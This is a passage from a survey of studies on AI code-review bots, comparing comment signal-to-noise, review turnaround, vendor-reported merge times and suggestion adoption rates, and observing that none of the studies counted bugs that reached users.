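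Chowdhury and colleagues examined the bots' comments on the 98 unmerged pull requests. They counted comments about something important, such as a crash, a security flaw or an architectural problem, as signal and the rest as noise. In 59 of the 98 pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were signal. GitHub's Copilot averaged about 20% signal.

They conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment, but they did not measure noise in merged pull requests, where it may have been just as common. They found signal partly by searching for keywords, and their two categories did not explicitly include ordinary wrong results, so a comment reporting that back-to-back bookings clash could have counted as noise.

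Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. After the projects began using AI agents as reviewers, the time to a decision per thousand changed lines fell by 2.5 days in projects that had adopted AI gradually and by 4.5 days in those that switched quickly to agents. It did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers.

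Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process, not by bugs. Most of the increase in warning signs came from one rule, which flags a reviewer who handles at least half of an author's pull requests. A bot that reviews every pull request triggers this rule whether or not its reviews are good.

Vendors report better results. Wang and Smith say the mean time to merge at OpenHands fell by 58% after the company introduced its review bot in one of its own repositories. The bot published more than 1,000 reviews in six months, and 23% of pull requests went through several rounds. Other things, including the models, presumably changed during those months too, and there was no comparison group. He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests at the company they studied took about 20% longer than others to go from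 first human review to merge.

Kodus, another vendor, reports in *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026) that developers adopted 33% of its reviewer's 180,739 suggestions, and that the monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% over eight months. The Codex reviewer's 46% is in the same range, though the two companies may count adoption differently.

Of these studies, only the one by He and colleagues measured reverts and later fixes, and none counted the bugs that reached users. A company could count them by running the reviewer on a random half of its pull requests and later tracing each reported bug to the change that introduced it, as CRBugBench did for open-source projects.
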